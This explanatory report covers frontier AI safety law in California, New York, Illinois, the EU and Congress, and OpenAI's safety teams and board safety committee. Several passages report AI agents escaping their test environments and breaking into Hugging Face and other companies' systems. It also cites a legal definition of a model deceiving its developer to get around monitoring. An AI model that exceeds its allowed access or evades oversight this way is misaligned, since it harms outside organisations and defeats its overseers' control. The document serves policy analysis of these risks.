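After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and policy experts, which published its report in June 2025. Wiener drew on the report for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

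The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. Newsom signed this law even though it kept SB 1047's training threshold and added a revenue threshold, so it is hard to believe that the focus on large models was a decisive reason for his veto of SB 1047.

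A large developer must write, publish and comply with a *frontier safety framework*, a document that sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards and who decides. The framework must describe, among other things, how the company assesses catastrophic risks, secures its weights, uses outside evaluators and manages models it runs only internally. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and outsiders' role in them. It also sends confidential summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months.

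The words "comply with" matter most because a company that breaks its own framework now breaks the law in California, whereas before 2026 it mainly risked embarrassment. The legislature explained in the text that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. This directly answers the substitution claim, though the legislature kept much of the voluntary system.

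SB 53 mainly preserved companies' freedom to write their own rules. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) explains that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures it requires. A company can adopt a modest framework, or weaken a strict one if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. SB 1047 had no fixed list of tests either, but it required reasonable care and barred releases that posed an unreasonable risk. SB 53 does neither, and it doesn't require a framework to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the company has followed it.

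The July 2025 draft of the bill would have required large developers to undergo a yearly independent audit of their compliance from 2030. That requirement had been removed by 5 September, one of more than a dozen changes that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection says narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The maximum fine fell from $10 million to $1 million per violation, and the revenue threshold rose from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, two business associations whose members include technology companies, opposed it even after the changes, though the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions.

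A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. Only the Attorney General can seek it, and without an audit, the office must learn of violations from published documents, confidential reports, whistleblowers or the press. The law does forbid false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

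The rewrite also narrowed which incidents developers must report. SB 1047 would have covered any incident that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, including a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Under SB 53, a loss of control counts only if it causes death, bodily injury or harm on the scale of a catastrophe. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. An AI agent that breaks into another company's systems and steals data could therefore fall outside the definition. Developers have 15 days to report a covered incident, or 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

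### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version resembled SB 1047. It barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislative leaders agreed to amend it, and the amendments replaced much of the text with California's.

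New York's final law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires companies above the same training and revenue thresholds as SB 53 to publish and follow a framework. It drops the bar on release and lowers the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, a stricter deadline than California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee developers, but the law does not require an independent audit.

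Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) points out that this goes further than the California and New York laws. The three laws are otherwise very similar in scope and substance, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The audits start in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law takes effect (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). SB 1047 would have required audits two years earlier, and the draft of SB 53 two years later.

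The Illinois audit checks whether a company followed the rules in its own framework, so if those rules are lax, a clean report may reassure the public more than it should. Newsom's worry about a false sense of security fits this combination of lax rules and clean audits better than it fitted SB 1047.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union (EU) regulates smaller models as well. Its AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, regardless of the developer's revenue.

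Developers of these models must evaluate them (including by red-teaming), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released from that date, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties.

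The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission how it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Signatories promise to write a framework, follow it and send the Commission a report on each new model. They also promise to have independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, with exceptions such as when a model is about as safe as one they have already assessed, or when they have looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code falls between a voluntary commitment and a law. Nobody has to sign it, but a signatory that ignores it loses its easiest way to prove it complies with the Act.

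The Commission can also do some checking itself by demanding documents, appointing experts and obtaining access to a model to evaluate it. It can restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe €300 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of SB 53. The unit that evaluates models has only 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

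| Law | Must a company follow its own framework? | Must an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Yes, and it had to reflect reasonable care | Yes, yearly audit from 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No, but the company must disclose how far it used outside evaluators |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from 2027 | No |
| Illinois's Safety Measures Act | Yes, from 2027 | Yes, yearly audit from 2028 |
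| EU AI Act | Indirectly, if it signed the Code of Practice | Under the Code, usually for the riskiest models; the Commission may also evaluate any model |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on making developers publish and implement safety frameworks. The second column supports this finding, but the third shows much less agreement on verification, without which a law only binds developers to a promise that nobody checks.

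### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its models' break-in at Hugging Face that July. Bonta's office had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint names both the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company. It accuses them of ignoring warning signs, monitoring their experiments poorly and misleading the public about safety.

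The case relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on its law of public nuisance, which protects rights that a community shares. Both long predate frontier AI. The Unfair Competition Law can apply to voluntary promises, because a company that advertises precautions it does not take may be deceiving its customers. It can also apply to violations of other statutes, so a breach of SB 53 would be an unlawful practice.

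The complaint's most striking allegation is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, investigators with a subpoena learned of about three times as many incidents as the public had. The figures come from one side in a lawsuit and may depend heavily on what each side counts as losing control.

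Bonta also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab had identified, and that OpenAI had since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). His complaint about being singled out is partly fair. Anthropic had disclosed similar incidents, and Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a test (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). But the attack can still have been foreseeable if other labs had the same problem, and their incidents do not rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own.

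The state is seeking a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. Courts can count violations in other ways, such as by the number of customers a company misled, which can produce far larger totals. Bonta is also seeking restitution, any profits from the alleged practices, and orders to change how the company works. Such an order could set specific conditions for OpenAI's tests, which SB 53 does not do.

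### The Commission's first requests

According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the European Commission's AI Office began by sending OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information, after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. They resemble the questions American senators asked in 2024, but a company that fails to answer the AI Office, or answers misleadingly, risks a fine.

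Formal investigations of both companies could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. It wanted more information about the breaches, including whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

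The Commission has a legal difficulty because the break-ins happened during tests, and the AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the companies had not intended their models to have real-world access. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, an interpretation that legal experts had questioned in October.

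Researchers need room to study dangerous abilities before a model is ready for sale, and a law that treated every failed experiment as a violation might discourage the tests that find problems. But an exemption for testing makes less sense when the test itself can hurt someone outside the company. SB 1047's bar on release left the same gap, because its drafters had also assumed that the main danger would begin when a company released a model.

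### The federal bills of 2026

Congress has still not passed a comparable law. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One measure under discussion would require developers to report incidents and submit to outside audits.

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a broad bipartisan draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, the Massachusetts Democrat who had questioned Altman in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) compares that draft with the state laws. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier models in July 2026 (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has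 not formally joined the new version.

By December it had two stronger competitors. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare all three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ most in who checks a model and against what standard:

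- The revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also relies on such organisations, but a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use as well as before release. Models would have to meet government standards.

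The SAFE AI Act comes closest to filling the gap that the 2026 incidents exposed, because its checks would begin before a company used a model internally. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three but object that most of its measures would start only after 18 months, a long time at the current pace of AI development.

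Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argues that it might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. The company had supported SB 53 and given SB 1047 qualified approval, so it has not simply opposed regulation. Even so, a developer that helps to write the law has a stake in its provisions on oversight and penalties for breaches.

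The executive branch has moved faster than Congress. The White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, which would be a year before the Illinois requirement starts. But a White House deadline, like Biden's reporting duty, is easier to withdraw than a statute is to repeal.

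## Safety teams: created, moved and dissolved

The new state laws and the EU's Code of Practice mostly let each company decide which of its staff do safety work. OpenAI changed its arrangements several times in 2024 and again in 2026.

Reorganising safety teams can change who does the work, whom they report to, and who has the power to delay a model. A company can change one of these without the others, for instance by giving a team a new manager but the same members and duties. Outsiders usually hear about names and managers first, because companies announce them and departing staff mention them. The power to delay a model matters more, but it is much harder for outsiders to see.

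Reports that a company has "disbanded" a team can mean that it abolished the unit, with its name, leader and budget, that it moved the members to other teams, or that the work stopped. Members who move may continue the same work. OpenAI has dissolved several safety teams and moved their members to other teams, but outsiders can rarely tell how much of the work continued.

### OpenAI's teams in 2024

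| Team | Its job | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people | Formed July 2023, dissolved May 2024 |
| Preparedness | Testing models for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons | Formed October 2023; reportedly disbanded July 2026, which OpenAI disputes |
| Safety Systems | Making the models that OpenAI releases safe to use | Placed under a research executive in July 2026 |
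| AGI Readiness | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI | Dissolved October 2024 |
| Mission Alignment | Keeping the company's work in line with its mission | Formed September 2024, dissolved February 2026 |

In July 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would empower its trust and safety teams. Dave Willner, the head of its trust and safety team, stepped down that month. By December the company had given up looking for a successor and was dividing trust and safety work among three teams, Safety Systems, Superalignment and Preparedness, according to a report in The Information summarised in techyes' *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). It is unclear whether this broke the promise, since three teams might well have more power than one.

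Superalignment was the first of the new teams to close. Its leaders, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, both resigned in mid-May 2024, and within days OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members into its wider research, as Morris (2024) reports in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*. OpenAI said that spreading the group across its research would help it reach its safety goals. John Schulman, another co-founder, took over the work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

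Leike gave a very different account, writing that "safety culture and processes" had come second to "shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed.

Superalignment studied future systems and had no formal say over releases, so its end did not remove anyone's right to delay a model. But OpenAI lost two leaders senior enough to argue with Altman, including Sutskever, who had sat on the board that dismissed Altman. Schulman left for Anthropic in August, less than three months after taking over the team's work.

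In July OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry, the MIT professor who had led Preparedness, to a project on AI reasoning. The company did not announce the move, and the press reported it the same week the five senators wrote to Altman. Altman then said on X that Mądry was working on an important research project, and that Joaquin Quiñonero Candela and Lilian Weng, who ran Safety Systems, would take over Preparedness as part of unifying the company's safety work.

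The Preparedness team kept its name and responsibilities. When OpenAI released its first o1 models in September, it published the risk ratings its rules required, including "medium" for chemical and biological weapons. Critics were more worried about the team losing Mądry. A former senior employee later said that Mądry had been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI with any real power.

That is one anonymous opinion, and Mądry had little formal power. Under the Preparedness Framework that OpenAI published in December 2023, his team measured the risks and an internal advisory group made recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate then decided, and the board could reverse the decision. Mądry's move therefore didn't change who had the formal power to delay a model. But a manager whom the chief executive trusts can sometimes delay a launch without formal authority, and a successor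 may not be able to.

On 16 September OpenAI wrote that it had reorganised its research, safety and policy teams to work together more closely. It did not explain which teams had moved or who now reported to whom, so the change is hard to judge from the statement. In the same announcement, OpenAI gave the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) authority to delay a release. This changed who could stop a model, but the power went to directors rather than to any of the teams.

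Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the two former OpenAI employees who defended SB 1047, told Fortune (2024) in August that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety at the company and only about 16 remained. He thought that people were "individually giving up", and did not describe a purge. Meanwhile, OpenAI's total workforce more than doubled in about a year, to about 1,700 employees.

Kokotajlo's figures are estimates, and he had left in April. They also depend on whom he counted, because someone who trains ChatGPT to refuse dangerous requests does safety work but may not work on AGI safety. If he was roughly right, the company had lost almost half of a small specialist group, and closer cooperation among those who stayed would not have replaced them.

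The AGI Readiness team ended in October, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. Brundage wanted to publish more freely and thought he could do more from outside the industry. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI, and neither was the world. The team's economic research went to OpenAI's new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji, but Brundage did not say where the other staff would go, according to Fortune (2024).

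OpenAI replied that it supported Brundage's decision to do policy research elsewhere, which explains his resignation better than the team's closure. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage, left a few weeks later. She told colleagues that with Brundage and the team gone, she could pursue OpenAI's mission more effectively from outside. AGI Readiness had only given advice, so again nobody lost the right to delay a model, but OpenAI no longer had a team whose job was to tell the company if it was not ready.

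OpenAI dissolved both Superalignment and AGI Readiness after their leaders resigned, so it is hard to tell whether the company wanted less of this work or saw no point in keeping a unit without the person who built it. It could have appointed new leaders, though, as it did at Preparedness.

### Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2024

Google also reorganised its safety work in 2024. In January it broke up Responsible Innovation, which had reviewed projects against the company's published AI principles, and moved most of the members to its trust and safety department. In February Google DeepMind combined its existing safety teams and some new ones into an organisation called AI Safety and Alignment, led by Anca Dragan, a professor at Berkeley. In April Google moved other teams working on responsible AI from Google Research into Google DeepMind. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, said this would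 bring them closer to where the company built its models.

OpenAI had given much the same reason for dispersing Superalignment. But Google DeepMind kept a separate team for AGI risks, which reported in August that it had grown by 37 percent since the start of the year. So a company can bring safety staff closer to its model builders without shrinking or abolishing their team. Google did not announce that Dragan's organisation could stop a release.

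Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, required the company to appoint a responsible scaling officer. Under the October 2024 version, this officer and the chief executive decide together whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the safeguards are good enough to release it. The officer also receives employees' reports of possible breaches and must tell the board about serious ones.

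Of the three companies, Anthropic was the clearest about which member of staff could delay a model, but that person was not independent of the people building the models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, held the post first. In October 2024 it passed to Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the company's chief science officer. Kaplan helped to make the models more capable and also judged whether they were safe enough. He had written authority to refuse approval, which the head of Preparedness at OpenAI lacked, but he also had a strong interest in approving the models.

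Some of the people who left OpenAI went to Anthropic. Leike joined in May 2024 to lead a new team on the problems Superalignment had studied, a move covered in Improve the News' *Former OpenAI Safety Lead Joins Rival Startup*. The research therefore continued, but OpenAI no longer had the benefit of doing it in-house. Anthropic has also had departures, including Mrinank Sharma, the head of its Safeguards Research team, who resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to "let our values govern our actions", but gave no specific reason for leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

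### OpenAI merges safety with research

In February 2026, OpenAI dissolved its Mission Alignment team and assigned the members to other roles, according to Ropek's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (2026). The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". That spring, The Information reported that the safety teams now answered to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the president, according to Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026).

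On 10 July Zeff reported in Wired that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving after another reorganisation. Chen had told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain replaced Heidecke as interim head. If both accounts are right, the July change probably put one more research executive between the safety teams and Altman.

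Chen argued, in part, that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety staff to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay a product.

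A more cynical reading is that OpenAI was clearing away obstacles to faster releases, though even the technology site Gizmodo, which is otherwise sarcastic about the turnover, concedes that there is no direct evidence for this. Glaese's background also counts in the company's favour, because she was already its head of alignment and had not come from the product side. But under the new structure, the same executive would hear both sides if the safety staff wanted to delay a model and the researchers did not, and Chen's memo, as reported, did not explain what would happen then.

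More safety staff left that summer. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) lists Achiam, the head of ethics Chloé Bakalar, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams. In 2025 Agarwal chaired the internal group that advises on which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI was also shedding other executives before a planned stock market listing, so these departures are weak evidence that it was targeting safety in particular.

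### The dispute over Preparedness

In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after its models had broken into Hugging Face. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the report and later added an OpenAI spokesperson's denial, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI that improves itself, all reporting to Jain.

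The two sides mostly agree on the facts. Senior staff in existing teams each took over one kind of risk. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI hired from Anthropic in February to run Preparedness, moved to work on self-improving AI. If no single leader below Jain still covers all the risks, OpenAI has come close to dissolving the team, even if it keeps the name. OpenAI has not ended the work, and The Next Web found no sign that anyone had lost a job.

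OpenAI had done something similar before. In April 2025, after Candela moved to another job, a spokesperson described preparedness work as spread across several teams, with the advisory group in charge of governance. The company later looked for a new head of Preparedness and hired Scandinaro, which suggests that it saw a need for the role.

Brockman defended the latest change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. An unnamed source told the Financial Times that staff were increasingly anxious that the company was not paying enough attention. The Next Web mainly objects that no single team now sees all the risks together. If a model finds software flaws and also acts without permission, for example, each specialist might consider only half of the danger.

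In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached the "critical" level in its framework. So the company could still restrain itself after the change. But OpenAI did not say who made the decision, and the team that had just lost its leader may have done much of the testing behind it. Under the framework, Preparedness assessed the model and the company's leaders decided, so The Next Web overstates the team's power when it writes that under the old structure "a named team owned that call".

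The slowdown may also have come late. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...*, reported that some AI safety experts thought the models that attacked Hugging Face in July might already have reached a level of risk at which OpenAI's rules required a temporary halt. Such a rule works only if someone is willing to declare that a model has reached that level before the evidence is overwhelming.

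### Embedded or separate?

The best argument for embedding safety staff in research and product teams is that a separate team often gets involved too late. By the time it receives a finished model, the company has a launch date, and a serious objection is harder to act on. For example, OpenAI's Preparedness team was separate in 2024 and reportedly had about a week to test GPT-4o before the launch. An embedded researcher might have found problems months earlier, when they were easier to fix. The Next Web adds that warnings sent to a central team can be filed and forgotten.

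Embedding safety staff in a development team gives them more chances to be heard, but it can also make them easier to overrule. Their manager usually has a model to finish, and decides their pay and next project. Most disagreements will be small, and a good working relationship probably achieves more in those than a formal veto. Independence matters in the rare case where safety staff want to stop a release that everyone else on the team wants.

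A separate team also makes it easier to see what a company spends on safety. OpenAI had promised computing power for safety work when it announced the Superalignment team, so reporters could ask the team's members whether they had received it. The promise became much harder to check once Jason Kwon told the senators that it covered safety work across the company, because a researcher who splits the week between safety and making a model more useful can be counted under either heading.

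The Hugging Face attack does not settle the argument. OpenAI's agents first got past the company's internet barrier in May 2026, when Preparedness still had its own head, so the changes of July 2026 can't have caused the initial failure. But by May OpenAI had dissolved Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment, and the remaining safety teams reportedly answered to the chief research officer, so the attack was not a fair test of an independent team either.

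David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in October 2026 and argued that AI companies should run like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026). He objected to OpenAI's habit of releasing systems and fixing the problems that appear, which he thought "guarantees periodic failures" (quoted from his essay in Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026).

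American nuclear plants use both arrangements. The engineers who run a reactor are responsible for its safety, but federal rules also require quality assurance staff to report to managers senior enough to protect them from pressure over cost and schedule. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia similarly recommended that NASA headquarters directly fund an independent engineering authority with no responsibility for the shuttle programme's costs or deadlines.

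The comparison is imperfect because nuclear engineers have detailed standards to check against and a regulator to support them. A safety team at an AI company often has to invent the test as well as run it, which requires working closely with the people who build the models. This is a good reason to embed most safety researchers, but a much weaker reason to embed all of them, since a company could also keep a small group with its own budget and a written right to stop a release or a dangerous test.

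None of the three companies clearly had such a group in 2024. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer had the written right to stop a release but also helped lead research, while Google DeepMind had a growing safety organisation with no announced right to stop one. OpenAI gave a board committee the power to delay a release, but its members have to rely on employees to tell them when to use that power.

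## Board safety committees and what makes them independent

A board committee is a small group of directors to whom the full board gives a particular job, such as overseeing the company's accounts or its executives' pay. Stock exchanges generally treat directors as independent if they don't work for the company and have no significant business with it. That definition is too narrow for a committee that may have to stop a profitable product, because its members also need information and power. Five questions test its independence better:

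1. Who appoints the members, and who can remove them?
2. What do the members stand to gain or lose from a release?
3. Can they get information that managers have not selected?
4. What can they decide without anyone else's agreement?
5. To whom outside the company do they answer?

A committee needs reasonable answers to all five questions. The power to stop a release, for example, is of little use to directors who never hear about safety problems.

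OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has existed in three versions:

| | May 2024 | September 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Four directors, including the chief executive, and five employees | Four directors, none of them executives | Four people, with a chair who sits only on the nonprofit's board |
| Power over a release | Could make recommendations to the board | Could delay it, "along with the full board" | Can halt it, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it |
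| Source of information | Its own members and outside advisers | Briefings by company leaders, contact with safety teams | The chair can also attend the company's board meetings |
| Outside body with a say over the committee | None | None | The attorneys general of California and Delaware |

### OpenAI's committee in 2024

OpenAI's board formed the committee on 28 May 2024, within two weeks of Superalignment's leaders leaving. OpenAI (2024) named four directors to lead it: Bret Taylor as chair, Adam D'Angelo, the former Sony general counsel Nicole Seligman, and Sam Altman. The other members were the chief scientist and the heads of preparedness, safety systems, alignment and security. Paul Nakasone joined in June.

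Six of the nine original members therefore worked for OpenAI, namely Altman, the chief executive, and five employees under him. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board, where Altman also had a seat. This arrangement gave nobody a check on Altman, but it was a reasonable way to review the company's procedures, since the employees knew them better than any outside director could.

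The committee's first task was to evaluate and develop OpenAI's safeguards over 90 days. By the end of that period, two of the committee's five in-house experts, Aleksander Mądry and John Schulman, had left their safety posts.

In *An update on our safety & security practices* (16 September 2024), OpenAI adopted recommendations in five areas: governance, security, transparency, work with outside organisations, and a single safety framework for all models. The most definite change was to the safety committee itself. Much of the text was vague. OpenAI said it would "explore more opportunities" for independent testing, and it did not publish the committee's findings about its existing safeguards.

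Altman, Taylor and the employees left the committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and had joined OpenAI's board in August, became chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. The new membership had far fewer conflicts of interest, though a board that included Altman still chose the members.

The new committee's power was less clear. OpenAI wrote that the committee would oversee launches "along with the full board" and have authority to delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. The committee might be able to impose a delay by itself, or to start one that the board can end. It might instead need the board's support for any delay, in which case it could still do little more than recommend. In the announcement, OpenAI did not say who decides when a concern has been resolved, or mention a power to stop training or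 internal tests.

The board set out the committee's authority in a written consent dated 15 September. That document would probably settle the matter, but OpenAI had still not published it two years later. The best public clue is California's 2025 agreement with OpenAI, which describes the power to halt a release as one the committee already had and does not mention the full board's approval. That favours the first reading. But a board can normally replace the members of its committees, so a majority might not need a formal right to overrule them.

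OpenAI's leaders were to brief the committee on safety evaluations, and its members would have regular contact with safety and security staff. The contact with staff matters more for independence, but OpenAI did not say who would choose those staff or whether they could speak to the committee without an executive present.

### The attorneys general's conditions

In September 2024 OpenAI was planning to convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit would no longer control. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed to avoid objections from those in Delaware, where the nonprofit is incorporated, and California, where it operates. OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control after pressure from both offices, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). In October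 2025 the two attorneys general agreed, with conditions, not to oppose a revised version.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains the more detailed terms. Those that bear on the committee are:

- The SSC is a committee of the nonprofit, not of the company.
- It can require safeguards, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release.
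- A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The chair cannot be a director of the company, but may attend all meetings of its board and committees and receives the information its directors regularly get.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
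- Within a year, at least one more director must serve only on the nonprofit's board.
- The nonprofit must tell the Attorney General in advance about any material change to the SSC's authority.

The approval right could matter more than the power to halt releases, because it covers how the company develops models as well as how it deploys them. It might therefore apply to a dangerous internal test. But its scope depends on the wording of the contract, which the Attorney General was to receive and the public has not seen.

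California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without the state's written consent. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". Both offices reserved the right to go to court, according to Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*. The memorandum gives no such right to employees, users or companies that OpenAI's models harm. It also sets no penalties, so a court would have to decide the remedy.

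Under these conditions, two public officials can enforce an internal arrangement that OpenAI could previously have changed at will. The conditions did much less about who sits on the committee. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that campaigned against the restructuring, Kolter is the only one of the nonprofit's ten directors who isn't also a director of the company. By September 2026, about a month before the deadline, OpenAI had not named the second nonprofit-only director.

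The three directors who joined Kolter on the committee in 2024 are also responsible for the company's commercial success. D'Angelo has another interest because Quora's chatbot platform, Poe, is a major customer of OpenAI. A director with two seats has to weigh investors' interests in most decisions but disregard them in decisions about safety. California requires annual training on this conflict, but the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide it.

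Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Some evidence of the nonprofit doing so emerged seven months later.

### Has the committee ever delayed a model?

Kolter testified on 12 May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman. In the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said its requests for information or data before a final review had delayed models on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back.

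So the committee has had some effect, and Weissman's description was too strong. But the public does not know which models Kolter meant, how long the delays lasted or what the committee was worried about. His word "requested" also leaves it unclear whether the committee gave an order or asked a favour. Nobody resisted, perhaps because OpenAI's managers respect the committee, or perhaps because it has only asked for short delays that did the company little harm. A long delay to an important model that Altman wanted to release would be a harder test.

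Less is known about the committee's part in the events of 2026. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation into the break-in at Hugging Face, but did not say whether anyone had told the committee in May or June that agents were getting out of their test environments. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI decided that August to slow work on its next model, Astra, but it is unclear whether the committee had any role in the decision.

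Outsiders cannot tell from this silence whether the committee examined the tests and approved them or never heard about them. Boards rarely publish their deliberations, and details of a model's weaknesses could help attackers. But OpenAI could, with little risk, name the delayed models, give the general reasons and publish the number of delays, which Kolter has already disclosed.

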